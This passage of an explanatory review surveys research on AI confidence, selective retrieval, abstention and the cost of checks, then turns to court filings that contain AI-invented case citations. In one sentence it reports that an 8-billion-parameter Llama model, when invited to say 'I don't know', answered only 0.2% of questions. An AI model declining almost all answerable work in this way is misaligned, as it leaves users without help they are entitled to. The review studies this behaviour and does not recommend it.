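EVADE, Raiaan and Fahad's own system, takes a second look at the image when the model's confidence in its first answer is low. The model picks the most relevant region, zooms in and answers again. The system gives the answer if the two answers agree and the confidence is high enough. If they disagree, the model considers both views together, and the system abstains if the confidence is still too low. This takes about two model calls per question.

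| Questions | Accuracy when answering everything | EVADE's accuracy when it answered | EVADE's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 74.1% | 72.0% | 96.8% |
| SLAKE | 70.7% | 66.9% | 84.9% |
| PathVQA | 63.9% | 68.9% | 70.5% |

EVADE reduced calibration error on all three sets, but its answers were more accurate only on PathVQA. There it gave about 15 fewer right answers and 14 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Replacing the region the model chose with a random one made almost no difference, so the second look seems to have tested the model's consistency without adding much evidence.

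In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) used a model's confidence to decide when to retrieve documents. The model first gives a provisional answer and its confidence in that answer. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system retrieves up to five passages and asks the model again. The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,000 questions and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with an accepted answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

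| When the system retrieves | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| When confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

Selective retrieval used a fifth fewer passages but 28% more tokens, because the system had to obtain a provisional answer before deciding whether to retrieve. It had no option to abstain. Selective retrieval's lead over constant retrieval is also doubtful. Only three of 18 comparisons showed a significant difference, and one of those favoured constant retrieval. On one question set, GPT-5.5's confidence triggered retrieval for every question, so choosing when to retrieve can't explain why its F1 was 0.015 higher than with constant retrieval. The overall lead was about the same, at 0.016.

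The extra tokens matter because, as *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) points out, model calls can use more resources than retrieval calls, yet researchers often overlook them and count only retrieval calls. The paper, which compares 35 methods, also found that established uncertainty measures were often more useful than newer, more complex methods.

Selective retrieval did better in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026), where the system checks for uncertainty at each step of a model's reasoning. On questions that require several facts, the system reached an F1 of 71.2% with 1.8 retrieval calls per question, while an older method reached 65.4% with 3.4 calls.

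For agents, Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, which identifies the stored facts an action depends on and runs only the checks that are worth the resources they use. They tested it on simulated tasks, many of which involved facts that they had changed since the agent stored them. By their main measure, the rate of harmful actions was 67% without checks, 24% when the agent checked everything, and zero with AMV-Guard (7% by a second measure). But AMV-Guard let only 44% of actions go ahead, compared with 63% when the agent checked everything. A fixed policy with the same information also reached zero, but it let 39% of actions go ahead and used about 50% more resources on checks.

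A system also needs to abstain when a search is unsuccessful. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding search improved accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but made models 12.8% less accurate at abstaining on unanswerable ones. Models repeatedly searched for answers that didn't exist, which made them more expensive to run.

None of these studies measured creativity. They used questions with known answers or tasks with checkable outcomes, so their systems never had to distinguish factual claims from invented content. The first step of the procedure, which must make that distinction for creative work to survive, therefore remains untested.

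### Leaving the decision to the model

Developers can also state the rewards and penalties in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. With these scores, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.7. They also asked the models to state their confidence and added principles such as making no assumptions without evidence.

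On a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. If it had kept to the 0.7 threshold, no more than about 30% would have been wrong. An external filter on its stated confidence did slightly better with the same share of questions answered, with 32% wrong, but the prompt did better than the filter with a Gemini model. Simply inviting models to say "I don't know" had less predictable effects. It led an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer only 0.2% of the questions.

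Models also misjudge when a check is worth its cost. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was best in 32 of them. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, and six of the seven models still paid for it. A program that applies the formulas from the worked example would avoid this mistake, but only if it had good estimates of the probabilities and costs.

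### Computing and labour costs

Some ways of checking a claim cost far more than others. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools for verifying citations. Rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per reference, while language models cost about 100 times as much. Running the model as an agent multiplies the cost by another two to five, without a proportional gain in accuracy. A language model is worth the cost mainly when many of the references are bad or when a person reviews the ones it flags. It makes sense to look up each reference with a cheap tool first and use a language model only for the unclear ones.

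Abstaining also costs something if a person then has to do the work. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a system where a small model answers first, a larger one takes over if confidence is low, and a human expert handles the questions that remain uncertain. The system tries to minimize

risk = P(wrong answer given) + λc × average computing cost + λa × P(abstention)

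The developer sets λc and λa to reflect how much computing and expert time matter compared with errors. Suppose that in the worked example each withheld answer, including any that fails the check, takes 0.5 points' worth of a doctor's time. The system should then abstain without checking only when its confidence is below about 0.38, instead of 0.51.

### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

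A system that gives a qualified answer relies on readers to notice the qualification. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be right. When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

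The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between the model's confidence and people's, and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A system's calibration is therefore of limited use to readers unless the wording conveys it. But the wording is only as reliable as the confidence it conveys, so it would make a model that is sure of a misconception more misleading.

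The wording of a hedge also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

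Readers who are given a source may not open it. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Skipping the source may be reasonable for a casual question, because an error does little harm and checking takes time, but it is much harder to defend in professional work.

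### Court filings with invented cases

Lawyers can look up a citation in minutes, and an invented one can get them fined or lose them a client. Suppose a real citation earns 1 point, an invented one loses 100, and a reliable lookup uses 0.1. The lookup is then worthwhile unless the lawyer is more than 99.9% sure the case exists. No current model justifies that much confidence, nor do the specialized legal research tools that Magesh and Surani described.

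Many lawyers have nevertheless skipped this check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who has taught legal data analysis in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is very high, all things considered.

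With few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing or that nobody noticed. In the Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026), UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh said that thousands may have escaped notice. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, so the database also can't show what share of them contain errors.

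The newspaper's main example is a dispute over a Labrador called Kyra. One lawyer cited two invented cases, and the opposing firm didn't check them. It repeated both citations in its own filings, including a draft order that a judge then signed. Three parties could have looked up the cases, but each apparently assumed someone else had.

Another lawyer, in Louisiana, relied on a self-check instead of an outside check. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a clerk found invented quotations in his first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

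Courts make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation. The judge's clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026, an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

A lookup alone would catch only some of these errors. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients before it for two years. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026), she had cited nonexistent cases, invented paragraphs in genuine judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. The court concluded that she had not checked some of the references and that a cursory search of its database would have revealed many of the errors.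 But someone would have had to read the real cases to find that they contradicted her argument.

The court also complained of the considerable time it had spent verifying her submissions. This helps explain why lawyers skip a check that seems clearly worthwhile. A lawyer who skips it saves time, while the court and the opposing side bear much of the burden of an error. Fines and bans shift more of that burden back to the lawyer.
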